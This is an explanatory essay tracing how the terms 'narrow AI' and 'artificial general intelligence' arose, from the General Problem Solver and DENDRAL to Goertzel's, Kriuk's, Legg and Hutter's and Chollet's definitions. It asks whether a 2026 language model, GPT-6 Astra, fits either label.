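# Why "narrow AI" and "general AI" do not describe broadly competent, socially influential systems

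## Where the division into narrow and general AI came from

Researchers, companies and journalists usually sort artificial intelligence into "narrow AI" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). A narrow system, such as a chess program, is competent at one task or a fixed set of tasks. An AGI would have broad and flexible competence, and by many definitions it would also match people at most mental work. Both phrases came into use around 2000, about forty years after AI research began, though the dispute behind them is nearly as old as the field. Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and its competitors, fit neither category well. They work across many subjects but still make errors that few people would make. They also affect what a great many people write and believe, which neither category describes.

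The awkwardness became public on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, and closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the briefing (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

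Researchers objected for different reasons. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, predicted that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, complained that nobody has a definition or measure stable enough to test the claim. Ben Goertzel and Joscha Bach, who both pioneered AGI research, also declined to call Astra AGI. Goertzel told Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that Astra only did faster what he could do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. Bach wants a system that learns better than people do from far less reading. These objections were only partly about what Astra could do. Walsh, Goertzel and Bach each had a different requirement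 for AGI, and Johnson doubted that AGI has any definite requirements.

Astra is a large language model. Developers make such a model by training a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values, to predict the next word in text. In post-training, they train it further, for instance on sample conversations and problems with scored answers, until it converses, follows instructions and uses tools. An AI agent is a model with access to software that lets it act over many steps towards a goal someone has given it. In the demonstration video that Fried describes, Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while also searching for food and booking a tennis court.

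A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule, which lets developers compare systems with one another and sometimes with people. Brockman pointed to Astra's score on one benchmark, ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, called Astra meaningful progress towards generalisation but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. Walsh explained in Information Age that the test covers fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation, which are a small part of what people mean by intelligence.

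### The General Problem Solver

The first generation of AI researchers had little need for a term like AGI, because they expected to build general machines fairly soon. Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* includes Marvin Minsky's 1970 forecast that machines would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics" and tell jokes.

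Herbert Simon, Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw wrote the General Problem Solver (GPS) in 1957, and *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) presented it. GPS works on any problem that can be described as a set of objects and a set of operators that change them. In logic, the objects are formulas and the operators are rules of inference. The program compares the current object with the goal, picks out the most important difference, and looks up an operator that affects that kind of difference. If the operator does not yet apply, GPS sets a smaller goal of making it apply and repeats the process for that goal.

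This method is called means-ends analysis, and its inventors explained it with an everyday example. A parent wants to get his son to nursery school, which is some distance away. He could cover the distance by car, but the car needs a battery. A repair shop has batteries, and he can contact the shop by telephone.

In one of the logic problems, GPS has to turn "R, and if not-P then Q" into "Q or P, and R". It detects that R is on the wrong side and swaps the halves. It then detects that one formula has an "if" where the other has an "or". It tries a rule, drops it because it doesn't make the problem easier, and finds a second rule that rewrites "if not-P then Q" as "P or Q". Finally, it swaps P and Q. The same procedure, given trigonometric identities instead of logical rules, proves that (tan x + cot x) sin x cos x = 1, using 33 goals and subgoals.

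GPS was "general" in a limited but precise sense: its problem-solving method was separate from the subject matter, so the same method could be used for several subjects. For each new subject, a person had to supply the objects, the operators, the kinds of difference and their order of importance. GPS could solve small formal puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi. On practical problems, the number of possible sequences of steps grew much too fast for any computer to search, a difficulty that AI researchers call the combinatorial explosion.

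*The Research of Allen Newell* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992) describes Newell's whole career, from GPS to a late system called Soar, as the pursuit of one question, the nature of the human mind. In 1976 he and Simon proposed that a machine that manipulates symbols has the necessary and sufficient means for "general intelligent action", and they meant this to cover human thought as well. So from early on, the best-known general program was also a model of a person, and general AI remained associated with the human mind for decades after the program was gone.

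### Generality against power

The next influential idea came from DENDRAL, a chemistry program that Edward Feigenbaum, Bruce Buchanan and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg built at Stanford to work out the structure of unknown molecules. It inferred the structure mainly from a mass spectrum, which an instrument produces by breaking up a sample with an electron beam and recording the quantity of fragments at each weight.

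Their first design was general in that it could, in principle, handle any organic molecule without rings. One part listed every chemically plausible arrangement of the atoms. Another predicted the spectrum each arrangement would give and compared it with the real one. But Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg explained in *On Generality and Problem Solving* (1971) that, in practice, the generator produced too many candidates and each test took too much computer time.

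They therefore wrote specialists, each a set of rules for one chemical family, to extract clues from the data before the search starts. The largest of the amines they tried has 14,715,813 possible structures. Applying the specialist's rules to the mass spectrum cut that to 1,284,792, and data from a second instrument, a nuclear magnetic resonance spectrometer, left one. The amine problems took about half a second on average. The three scientists estimated that the specialised methods were up to thirty thousand times faster than their most general ones.

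Feigenbaum and colleagues connected this with Feigenbaum's 1968 remark that there seems to be a kind of "law of nature" by which the more general a problem solver is, the less powerful it is. By 1969 Newell had reached the same view. He reasoned that every extra condition in the statement of a problem gives a method something more to exploit, so a general method, which must do without such conditions, has less to work with.

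DENDRAL provided real but limited evidence for the law. It compared more and less general ways of doing organic chemistry in a program whose rules were all either written by people or derived from a theory that people had written in. It is therefore not direct evidence about systems that learn their specialised knowledge from data. The DENDRAL group discussed, but did not adopt, what other researchers called the big switch hypothesis, which holds that a general problem solver is really a row of specialists with a switch that selects among them. The argument for it was an analogy with people, since a chess master is unlikely to be an expert algebraist as well. DENDRAL had such a switch, but it fell back on slow general procedures when no specialist was available, and the group thought this default was perhaps the switch's most important position. They had also begun to automate the production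 of specialists, with a program that derived the rules for a new chemical family from the general theory.

Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993), in *DENDRAL*, later described the strategy as using detailed knowledge of a task while seeking generality by acquiring that knowledge automatically. The wider field mostly kept only the use of detailed knowledge. Feigenbaum, in a note for Stanford's library catalogue, identified the 1971 paper as the first publication of the generalisation "knowledge is power". Programs that relied on such knowledge became known as expert systems. Each held the rules of a specialist trade and was of little use outside it. Industry and governments invested heavily in them in the 1980s, until confidence collapsed towards the end of the decade.

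British researchers had met a harsher version of the same argument in 1973. The Science Research Council, the main funder of university science in Britain, wanted help deciding which AI projects to support. Its head, Brian Flowers, asked James Lighthill, a celebrated hydrodynamicist, to survey the field. McCarthy noted in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with it. *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and comments from four other scientists.

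Lighthill sorted the work into three categories. Category A was advanced automation for practical purposes, and category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. Category B lay between them and consisted largely of robots and general problem-solving programs. In his survey, which became known as the *Lighthill report*, he judged category B a failure. He found the attempt to build a robot with hand-eye coordination and common sense entirely disappointing, and he rated chess programs no higher than human amateurs. He argued that general algorithms ran into the combinatorial explosion and became practical only with detailed rules for the particular problem. The DENDRAL group had found something similar and responded by attaching specialists to a general core. Lighthill expected that within 25 years researchers would abandon the core, while category A would become ordinary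 engineering and category C would join psychology and neurobiology.

By 1998, twenty-five years later, Lighthill's low opinion of chess programs looked wrong, since IBM's Deep Blue had beaten Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, the year before. His forecast about the field had held up better. Deep Blue could only play chess, and the few people who still wanted a general machine felt isolated.

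### Strong and weak AI

A second pair of terms, weak AI and strong AI, entered the discussion in 1980 and has confused it ever since. The philosopher John Searle introduced the distinction in a paper called *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. He used "weak AI" for the view that computer programs are useful tools for studying the mind, and "strong AI" for the view that a computer running the right program literally has a mind, with understanding and other mental states. Searle had no objection to weak AI, but he argued against strong AI with a thought experiment called the Chinese room. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of rules for handling Chinese characters. The person receives questions in Chinese and follows the rules to produce answers that a native speaker could have written, but still understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the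 same position.

Searle's question is whether a machine understands, and the answer doesn't tell us how many tasks it can do. The imagined rule book has instructions for answering any question, so the room can converse about as broadly as an educated speaker, yet Searle denies that there is any understanding in it. A machine that truly understood chess and nothing else would be very narrow, but it would still be an example of what strong AI claims is possible.

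People nevertheless conflated the two distinctions, partly because "strong" ordinarily means powerful. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used "strong AI" for machine intelligence at the human level and beyond. Today people commonly use "strong AI" to mean AGI and treat "weak" and "narrow" as near-synonyms, though some academic authors keep Searle's meaning. The confusion persists. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now use the term AGI either mean superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains, or are really asking whether the machine has a soul or is conscious. Even if language models understand nothing, that would not settle whether they are general.

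### Who first used the modern terms

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" goes back at least to 1997, when Mark Gubrud used it in a paper on nanotechnology and international security. Gubrud was worried about the strategic effects of fully automated military production and operations. He used the phrase for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could replace human intelligence in essentially any industrial or military operation. He therefore defined AGI partly by the human jobs it could take over. The paper did not start a research movement.

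A few years later, around 2002, Shane Legg, who went on to co-found DeepMind, suggested the same term, "artificial general intelligence", to Goertzel, who was looking for a title for a book of essays. Goertzel and others then made it the name of a research programme. This put them at odds with many AI researchers, who avoided talking about human-level machines because their field had a reputation for empty promises and they feared looking like dreamers. Goertzel told Musser that anyone who even mentioned building a machine that really thinks was considered "a nutcase".

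"Narrow AI" is harder to attribute to one person. Later authors tend to quote a passage from Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) do in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. Kurzweil puts the phrase in quotation marks and explains it as AI that performs "a useful and specific function that once required human intelligence to perform", at human levels or better. The passage establishes an early meaning of the phrase but does not prove that he invented it.

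Two features of Kurzweil's usage are now overlooked. He thought a narrow system could far outperform people at its own function, and he took the spread of such systems as evidence of progress, so he did not mean "narrow" as an insult. He also treated narrowness as a matter of degree. He expected narrow AI to "continue to become less narrow" as engineers combined methods and widened the domains of their programs, which meant a system could be partway between narrow and general.

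### What the two labels did

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that the term AGI caught on among researchers frustrated by the narrowing of their field in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Colleagues had become absorbed in single tasks such as games, and these researchers used the new term to try to return to the original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time and is now at the Hertie School in Germany, remembers the term as "a pejorative". She thinks it arbitrarily split the field into people doing meaningful work towards a machine that could do everything and people who were supposedly wasting their time. She adds that many of the supposedly limited projects, including game playing, later helped to advance machine intelligence.

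Both accounts can be true, and together they help explain why the terms "narrow AI" and "general AI" lasted. The division let mainstream researchers work on speech recognition or product recommendations and report results that others could check, without being expected to build a thinking machine. It also let the dissidents promise such a machine without having to defend the record of the field that had promised one before.

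The division also accommodated an older habit called the AI effect, in which people stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. Pamela McCorduck described the pattern in her history of the field, and a well-known joke defines AI as whatever hasn't been done yet. John McCarthy, who gave AI its name, reputedly said, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore", a line that Chilson and Schwitzgebel repeat. This happened with machine reading of printed text and with speech recognition. The standard example is chess, which many people regarded as a summit of human intellect before 1997. After Deep Blue defeated Kasparov that year, critics said it had only searched through a great many moves.

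Some philosophers argue that the AI effect is more than prejudice or a moving of goalposts to keep a special place for people, and the chess case gives them some support. It was once reasonable to guess that a machine able to beat the world champion would need abilities that were useful elsewhere. Deep Blue turned out to have none, so dropping chess as a test of general intelligence was a justified correction. Such corrections become a problem when they are automatic. Once "narrow AI" was available as a category, people could put each new success in it, and "general" could come to mean whatever machines had not yet managed. Musser thinks the leading AI companies are now trying to erase the boundary that the field used to keep redrawing.

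The two terms also carried an assumption about what a broadly capable machine would be like. Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe the usual picture as a single line, with narrow AI below people, AGI roughly level with them, and superintelligence above. A chess program ranks below a person on this line even though it plays better chess, because a person can do so many other things. The line therefore mixes how many things a system can do with how well it does them, and a system can easily rank high on one and low on the other. Pocket calculators, in Musser's example, are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

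Not everyone who used the terms defined general AI by human ability. Goertzel wrote in 2015 that AGI is an abstract notion with no intrinsic tie to human characteristics, and he has called the human level an arbitrary point. He also gave a practical reason why researchers kept returning to it: a human-level target is concrete, so people can test for it and compare results. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* shaped much of the later discussion, took human ability as his baseline. He granted that specialised software would have many uses, but thought a further set of profound issues would arise only with machines that had enough general intelligence to substitute for humans across the board. People who divided systems this way had little reason to look for deep social consequences in a machine that was broadly competent but unlike a person and far from a full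 substitute for one.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine holding a chessboard up to a self-driving car's camera and asking the best chess program to find its way to city hall. The car could not submit a legal move and the program could not find the way, but a person can do both. For most of the period in which the terms "narrow AI" and "general AI" took hold, people were the only familiar things that could, so it was natural to suppose that a machine that could do both would resemble people in other ways too.

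## What "narrow" means, and whether today's systems are narrow

Kurzweil described narrow AI as software that performs one useful and specific function. This description fits a chess program much better than a language model. Several researchers still call language models narrow, but they usually mean something else by the word. Current writing on AI uses "narrow" in at least four senses, and a system can be narrow in some but not others.

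On the single-task reading, a system is narrow if its designers built it for one task or for a list of tasks they fixed in advance. Agüera y Arcas and the Stanford computer scientist Peter Norvig use the word this way in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023). Their example is MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that diagnosed bacterial infections, recommended treatment and did nothing else. They also count a program with several tasks as narrow if its engineers anticipated every one of them.

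On the closed-scope reading, a system is narrow if there is a boundary around what it can do and it cannot apply what it has learned to very different contexts outside that boundary. The number of tasks it can do does not matter, so a narrow system may have an enormous range.

On the human-adaptation reading, a system is narrow if people have to reprogram, retrain or reconfigure it before it can handle a change in circumstances.

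On the brittleness reading, a system is narrow if it does its usual task much worse when conditions differ from those in its training. In *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, a monograph on AI between narrow and general, Kriuk (2026) distinguishes four ways conditions can change. The inputs can become unfamiliar while the task stays the same, or some answers can become more common. The right answer to the same input can also change, or someone can choose inputs to cause errors.

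### Four systems compared

A chess engine is narrow on the first three readings. It plays chess, it can do nothing else, and a programmer has to change it if the rules change. But it isn't brittle in the ordinary sense. Most games soon reach a position that nobody has played before, and the engine still plays it better than any person.

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold was built for one task with a closed scope, predicting the shape a protein folds into from its amino acid sequence. Researchers had to redesign and retrain it before it could also predict how proteins bind to drug molecules. AlphaFold works on many proteins whose shape nobody has measured, but it is less reliable for those with few known relatives.

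A feed-ranking algorithm orders the posts that a social network shows each user, typically by predicting which ones the user will click on, watch or answer. Many of these algorithms keep learning from new data, so they adjust to new posts and trends with little help. Kriuk still counts them as narrow, because a system that updates continuously can fail when conditions change abruptly and can lose what it learned earlier. People can also manipulate these algorithms by writing posts to suit the ranking.

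| System | Built for one task? | Closed scope? | People must adapt it? | Brittle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, while the rules stay the same |
| Protein-structure predictor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Somewhat |
| Feed-ranking algorithm | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Current language model | No, unless predicting words counts as its task | Disputed | Partly | In some conditions |

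The feed-ranking algorithm is narrow by nearly every definition, yet it influences what a great many people see each day. So even when a system is narrow, we can't conclude that it has little social effect.

The entries for the language model are the contested ones. Two writers have defended the label "narrow" for such models at length, one citing closed scope and the other citing human adaptation.

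### Goertzel's closed scope

*Generative AI vs. AGI* (Goertzel, 2023) proposes replacing "narrow" with "closed-scope". By this definition, language models are narrow AIs that don't look narrow, because their scope is broad "compared to any individual human mind". Their scope is limited to a subset of the tasks exemplified in material on the internet, and is tied to what people knew and could do when developers collected that material. Goertzel argues that people aren't limited this way, since many tasks that now appear online are ones nobody knew how to do a hundred years ago.

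The comparison is a little unfair because it sets a single model against all of humanity over a century. Most individuals never invent a new kind of task. Goertzel accepts that human intelligence also has limits and specialisms, but he argues that a model trained on the record of what people have done cannot extend what it does as people can.

He supported this with failures of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. The logician Selmer Bringsjord had asked it for a whole number n such that, if n is prime, then every positive integer is prime. Any whole number that is not prime, such as 4, works, because in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. GPT-4 got this wrong, although it could produce the standard proof that there are infinitely many primes, which is widely available online. In another test, it multiplied two large numbers and gave an answer about a thousand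 times too small.

Goertzel also made a more general argument about long chains of reasoning. Each step has some chance of being nonsense, and one bad step usually ruins everything after it. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, it gets through fifty steps without an error only about 8% of the time. So a model could improve enough to please its users and still be useless for real work in science or philosophy. Goertzel found it "very intuitively clear" that no variation on the transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT-4, would manage such reasoning at the level of PhD research.

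That prediction has failed, at least in mathematics. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a score of 98% for the model on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level problems. Astra also resolved or substantially advanced problems that had been open for decades, in fields from high-dimensional geometry to lattice cryptography, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). By early September 2026, an unreleased version of Anthropic's model Claude had also greatly strengthened mathematicians' work that had stood for decades on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859. Results like these were not on the internet to copy, so the scope of current models is not limited to what people knew when the training data was collected.

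If the closed-scope view defines scope by kinds of task as general as "proving theorems", it doesn't separate models from most working researchers. A defender of the view could say that a model that proves a new theorem is still inside its scope, because there are countless examples of proofs online. By the same reasoning, a mathematician who proves a new theorem is inside that scope too.

Unfamiliar games are a cleaner test. ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark that Brockman cited at Astra's launch, consists of small abstract games without instructions, so the player has to experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model with about 500 members of the public. On 96% of levels, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. It kept notes in a compact algebraic shorthand that it devised for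 the game it was playing. These results suggest that Astra's scope is not limited to tasks with examples in its training data, but they don't establish that its scope is open-ended. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize warns that they do not represent the open-endedness of the real world.

Goertzel still rejects the label AGI, but now for different reasons. In August 2025, he argued in TechRadar's *GPT‑5 Pro is brilliant, but it’s still nowhere near real AGI* that general intelligence needs knowledge grounded in external and internal experience, and that language models are far behind a one-year-old child in this respect. His 2023 paper had also called them programs rather than agents because they only continued a text when prompted, but that description is out of date now that agents act over many steps. He also argued that a person's goals arise from their life and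 change with it, while a model pursues a goal that a user supplies. Success at mathematics and games does little to answer that objection, but it concerns autonomy, and a system without goals of its own could still have a very wide scope.

### Kriuk's missing middle

Kriuk also concludes that today's systems are narrow, but for a different reason. He thinks the usual definition, intelligence confined to one task or domain, no longer works. Calling a language model narrow because it "only does language" makes the idea of a single domain meaningless, while calling it general erases the distinction between narrow and general. He therefore drops the range of tasks from the definition and calls a system narrow in a given setting if a person outside the system has to make every change in its behaviour that a change in the setting requires.

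Narrowness in this sense has nothing to do with ability, so a very capable system can be narrower than a modest one. In Kriuk's account, language models are mostly narrow because the human who adapts the system to each new use "has been moved, not removed". People still write and test the prompts, choose which documents the model can look up, and retrain it when its performance drifts.

Between narrow and general AI he places a stage called artificial adaptive intelligence. His headline definition concerns hyperparameters, the settings that people fix before a system starts work, such as how fast it learns or how many layers its network has. A system is adaptive to the extent that it needs no such settings from people while performing competitively across a diverse range of tasks. Kriuk offers a number for this, the adaptivity index:

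α = (1 − h / h_max) × ρ

Here h is the expected number of settings that people must choose before using the system on a new task, h_max is the number for a specialist system tuned by hand, and ρ is the system's performance as a fraction of the specialist's. Suppose the specialist needs 50 settings, and the new system needs 5 and performs 90% as well. The index is then (1 − 5/50) × 0.9, or 0.81. Every existing system needs some settings, and Kriuk does not claim otherwise.

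He acknowledges several difficulties. Some settings matter far more than others, so the count needs weights, which a person has to choose. Some decisions, such as the numerical precision of the hardware, are rarely listed. And a mechanism that chooses settings automatically has settings of its own, so an apparent reduction may only have shifted the work elsewhere.

A worse problem, which Kriuk does not resolve, is that the same model is nearly adaptive or plainly narrow depending on which of his passages one applies. His fuller definition allows settings that stay the same across all tasks, and it accepts learning from examples in the prompt as a way for a system to reconfigure itself. A chatbot with fixed settings that picks up new tasks from its conversations comes close to meeting that definition. Yet when Kriuk discusses language models, he counts every human decision behind them, from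 the choice of training text onwards, and concludes that they fail "comprehensively" on this criterion.

It is also unclear when a prompt counts as adaptation by a person. A new employee needs to be told what the job is, but people don't usually call the employee narrow for that reason. Kriuk partly answers this by crediting a model for the adjusting it does itself but not for what a prompt engineer does. As models need less careful prompting, they do more of the adjusting themselves, so his verdict should soften.

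Astra's games provide evidence both ways. In one setup, the model could write and run its own code, and it built a new set of tools for each game on its own. For a maze with guards, it started with a route-finding program, added rules for combat, then modelled the moving patrols and checked its predictions against the screen. But the score depended heavily on the harness, the software that people build around a model to pass it information and store its notes. At its best setting for each harness, Astra scored 62.7% with a standard one that let it carry forward only its own written notes, and 99.9% with one that preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. With little reasoning effort, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. This human decision about memory made more difference than most improvements to a model do. The gap is also some evidence of brittleness, because the games were the same.

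Kriuk's stage is not quite a midpoint between narrow and general. By his account, a program that tunes itself to solve one family of equations could be adaptive while doing nothing else, and an adaptive system still could not form new abstractions, check its knowledge against the world or set its own goals. He is also not the first to look for something in between. *Artifical Expert Expanded Narrow Intelligence and Proto AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes "artificial expert intelligence", a name its author traces to about 2018.

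### "It only predicts the next word"

The most common argument for calling language models narrow is that developers train them only to predict the next word. On this view, a system's real task is the one it was trained on, and a system with only one task is narrow.

The claim about training was roughly true of the first large language models, though they predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) calls the core idea "astonishingly simple": the model takes the question and whatever it has written of the answer so far, predicts the next token, adds it and repeats. But "next-token prediction" can refer either to this way of producing text or to a way of training, in which the model learns to predict each successive token of text that someone else wrote. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) argues that the two should be kept separate.

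Current models still produce text one token at a time, and *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) argues on that basis that a model with a "reasoning" feature is still a token-completion model. This describes the output correctly but is out of date as a description of the training. OpenAI says Astra was trained with both pre-training and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, developers give a model problems, score its attempts and adjust it so that successful attempts become more likely. The model learns to solve the problems, and there may be no existing text for it to match.

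The inference from a system's training to the tasks it can do is weaker still. In 2015 Agüera y Arcas's team at Google began building next-word prediction for Gboard, a phone keyboard that offers a few likely words above the keys. By 2021 Google had LaMDA, a far larger next-word predictor that could hold a conversation and pass a range of aptitude tests. Both had the same training task, but LaMDA could do much more, so knowing a system's training task does not tell us its range. Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, similarly argues that although engineers do build the models through next-token prediction, this description leaves straightforward questions about their output unanswered. He quotes the AI researcher Murray Shanahan as a proponent of reducing the models to next-token prediction, but even Shanahan thinks it noteworthy that next-token prediction is enough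 to solve reasoning problems the model has not seen before.

Agüera y Arcas argues that a system with only one task need not be narrow, because some single tasks contain many others. One example in his book *What Is Intelligence?*, which Antikythera publishes online, is completing the sentence "In stacked pennies, the height of Mount Kilimanjaro is". To do this well, a system has to know the mountain's height and a penny's thickness, then divide one by the other to get roughly 3.9 million. In another example, Jen has not gone outside for days since her dog died, so her friends decide to do something. To complete that sentence, a system has to guess what her friends think she feels. Any test that can be put into words can take this form, so he concludes that next-word prediction contains every task a person can do at a keyboard. He told Musser that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that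 a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity.

The reply shows that perfect prediction would require nearly every intellectual skill, but actual models are imperfect. Most next words are easy to predict, like the one after "Humpty" or "Once upon a", and a model can score well on average by getting those right. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* cites a finding that language models were already better than people at guessing the next token of web text, but notes that they might still plan poorly. Agüera y Arcas admits that he and most of his colleagues did not expect a good next-word predictor to turn into anything like real AI. The argument explains how one training task could produce broad competence, but showing that it did requires testing actual models.

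Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought in 2023 that tests had already shown AI models to be general. They pointed to the variety of topics, tasks, languages and media that the models handled, and above all to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a new task from a description or a few examples in the prompt. To illustrate this, they invented the task of finding "equiantonyms", pairs of opposites with the same number of letters, such as "love" and "hate". In their view, in-context learning extends a model's range from anything in its training data to anything a person can describe, which Goertzel's closed scope rules out.

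They conceded that the models of the time invented court cases and made simple arithmetic mistakes, and that passing a law exam did not make a model a lawyer. Still, they claimed the models were competent at "pretty much any information task" that people can do, that can be put in natural language and that has a measurable result. That claim was too strong for 2023, as Bringsjord's puzzle about primes shows. Within about a week, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus dismissed the essay in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023), placing it in a line of premature announcements going back to the 1960s, when Minsky apparently thought computer vision could be solved in one summer. The claim is much closer to being true for a model that solves open problems in mathematics and learns unfamiliar games without instructions.

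The word "narrow" is also hard to apply when the domain is language. GreaterWrong, a site that mirrors LessWrong, defines narrow AI as AI that operates only in a relatively limited domain, and rates language models as fairly general because the domain of text is large. Goertzel also started from the breadth of text, but concluded that the models were narrow with a huge scope. If a domain that includes law, chemistry, poetry and programming can still count as limited, "narrow" excludes very little.

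This objection doesn't apply to Goertzel's version as long as he can identify the boundary before a model reaches it, because a scope can be vast and still have limits. In 2023 he did identify one, placing research-level reasoning beyond it.

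## What "general" means, and why the definitions disagree

Astra can do the research-level mathematics that Goertzel placed beyond language models in 2023, but he and several other researchers still don't call it general. One reason is that definitions of "general" measure different things. Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter wrote a formula that defines intelligence without reference to people. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, wrote one for how efficiently a system learns new skills. Other definitions compare a system with people, either on a broad range of mental tasks or at paid work.

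### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence and looked for what they had in common. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game or an exam. They then turned the phrase into a formula:

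Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in E

The agent is π, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Σ adds up the results for all the environments.

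Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight in the sum. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to favour agents that prefer simple explanations, as intelligence tests already do. If a test asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, even though the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits those four numbers just as well and gives 58 next.

An example with invented numbers shows how the sum works. Suppose only three environments exist, and compare a chess engine with a simple program that learns from its recent results.

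| Environment | Complexity in bits | Weight | Chess engine's reward | Simple learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess how many of two coins land heads | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Press two buttons alternately | 4 | 1/16 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Play chess | 10 | 1/1024 | 1 | 0 |

The chess engine's universal intelligence is 1/1024, or about 0.001. The learner's is 0.5/8 + 0.8/16, or 0.1125, about 115 times as high. Legg and Hutter likewise ranked Deep Blue below a program that only keeps a table of which actions have worked well. They were less sure about people, who they thought might not score much higher than some learning algorithms because much of the brain is specialised for handling human senses.

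Nobody can calculate the exact value of the universal intelligence measure, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls the measure a theoretical definition that is unsuitable for testing real agents directly, and develops a version that a computer can estimate.

A deeper problem is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. This matters a great deal here, though for many purposes it hardly does, since translating from one language to another adds a fixed number of bits. If the toy example used a language in which chess takes 3 bits and the coin game 10, the chess engine would score 0.125 and the learner about 0.05.

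Leike and Hutter (2015) went much further in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proving that, with a suitable choice of language, any strategy a computer can follow scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. Their proof uses an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the favoured strategy but gives no reward ever again once it deviates. If that environment has a short enough description in the chosen language, every other strategy scores poorly. They concluded that the measure, which Hutter had helped to invent, is "entirely subjective". Even a definition designed to leave people out needs somebody to decide which environments count as simple.

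### Chollet's efficiency of learning

Chollet thinks that skill is the wrong thing to measure. Developers can buy almost any amount of skill at a task by building in knowledge or supplying practice, and the resulting system may be useless at anything else. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it needed. In slightly simplified notation, the formula is:

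Intelligence = the average, over all tasks T in the chosen scope, of ω × θ × Σ Pr(C) × GD / (P + E)

For each task, θ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and ω is the value the evaluator places on reaching that level. C is a course of training that gets the system to that level, and Pr(C) is the probability of that course. P stands for priors, the share of the solution the system had before training. E is the relevant new information it received during training.

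Generalisation difficulty (GD) runs from 0 to 1. It is high when the solution differs a lot from anything the system started with and from the simplest rule that worked in training. In one of Chollet's examples, a system learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule is that positive numbers are true. The test number, −0.1, is also true, so the rule fails. A program that remembered both examples and gave each new number the label of the nearest one would have been right.

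For example, two systems might solve the same task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6 and priors of 0.1. If one needs 0.2 units of experience and the other 0.5, dividing difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives 0.6/0.3 = 2 for the quick learner and 0.6/0.6 = 1 for the slow one. By this measure, the quick learner is twice as intelligent on this task, although both end up equally skilled.

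Chollet also disagrees with Legg and Hutter about whether to measure intelligence relative to humans. He regards human intelligence as highly specialised, but he thinks we can currently assess intelligence only within the range of tasks that matter to people. "An anthropocentric frame of reference is not only legitimate, it is necessary," he writes. Like theirs, his formula relies on Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate it exactly. The ARC-AGI benchmarks are a practical substitute. They are designed to require only the knowledge that Chollet believes people are born with, for instance that objects persist and that some things act towards goals.

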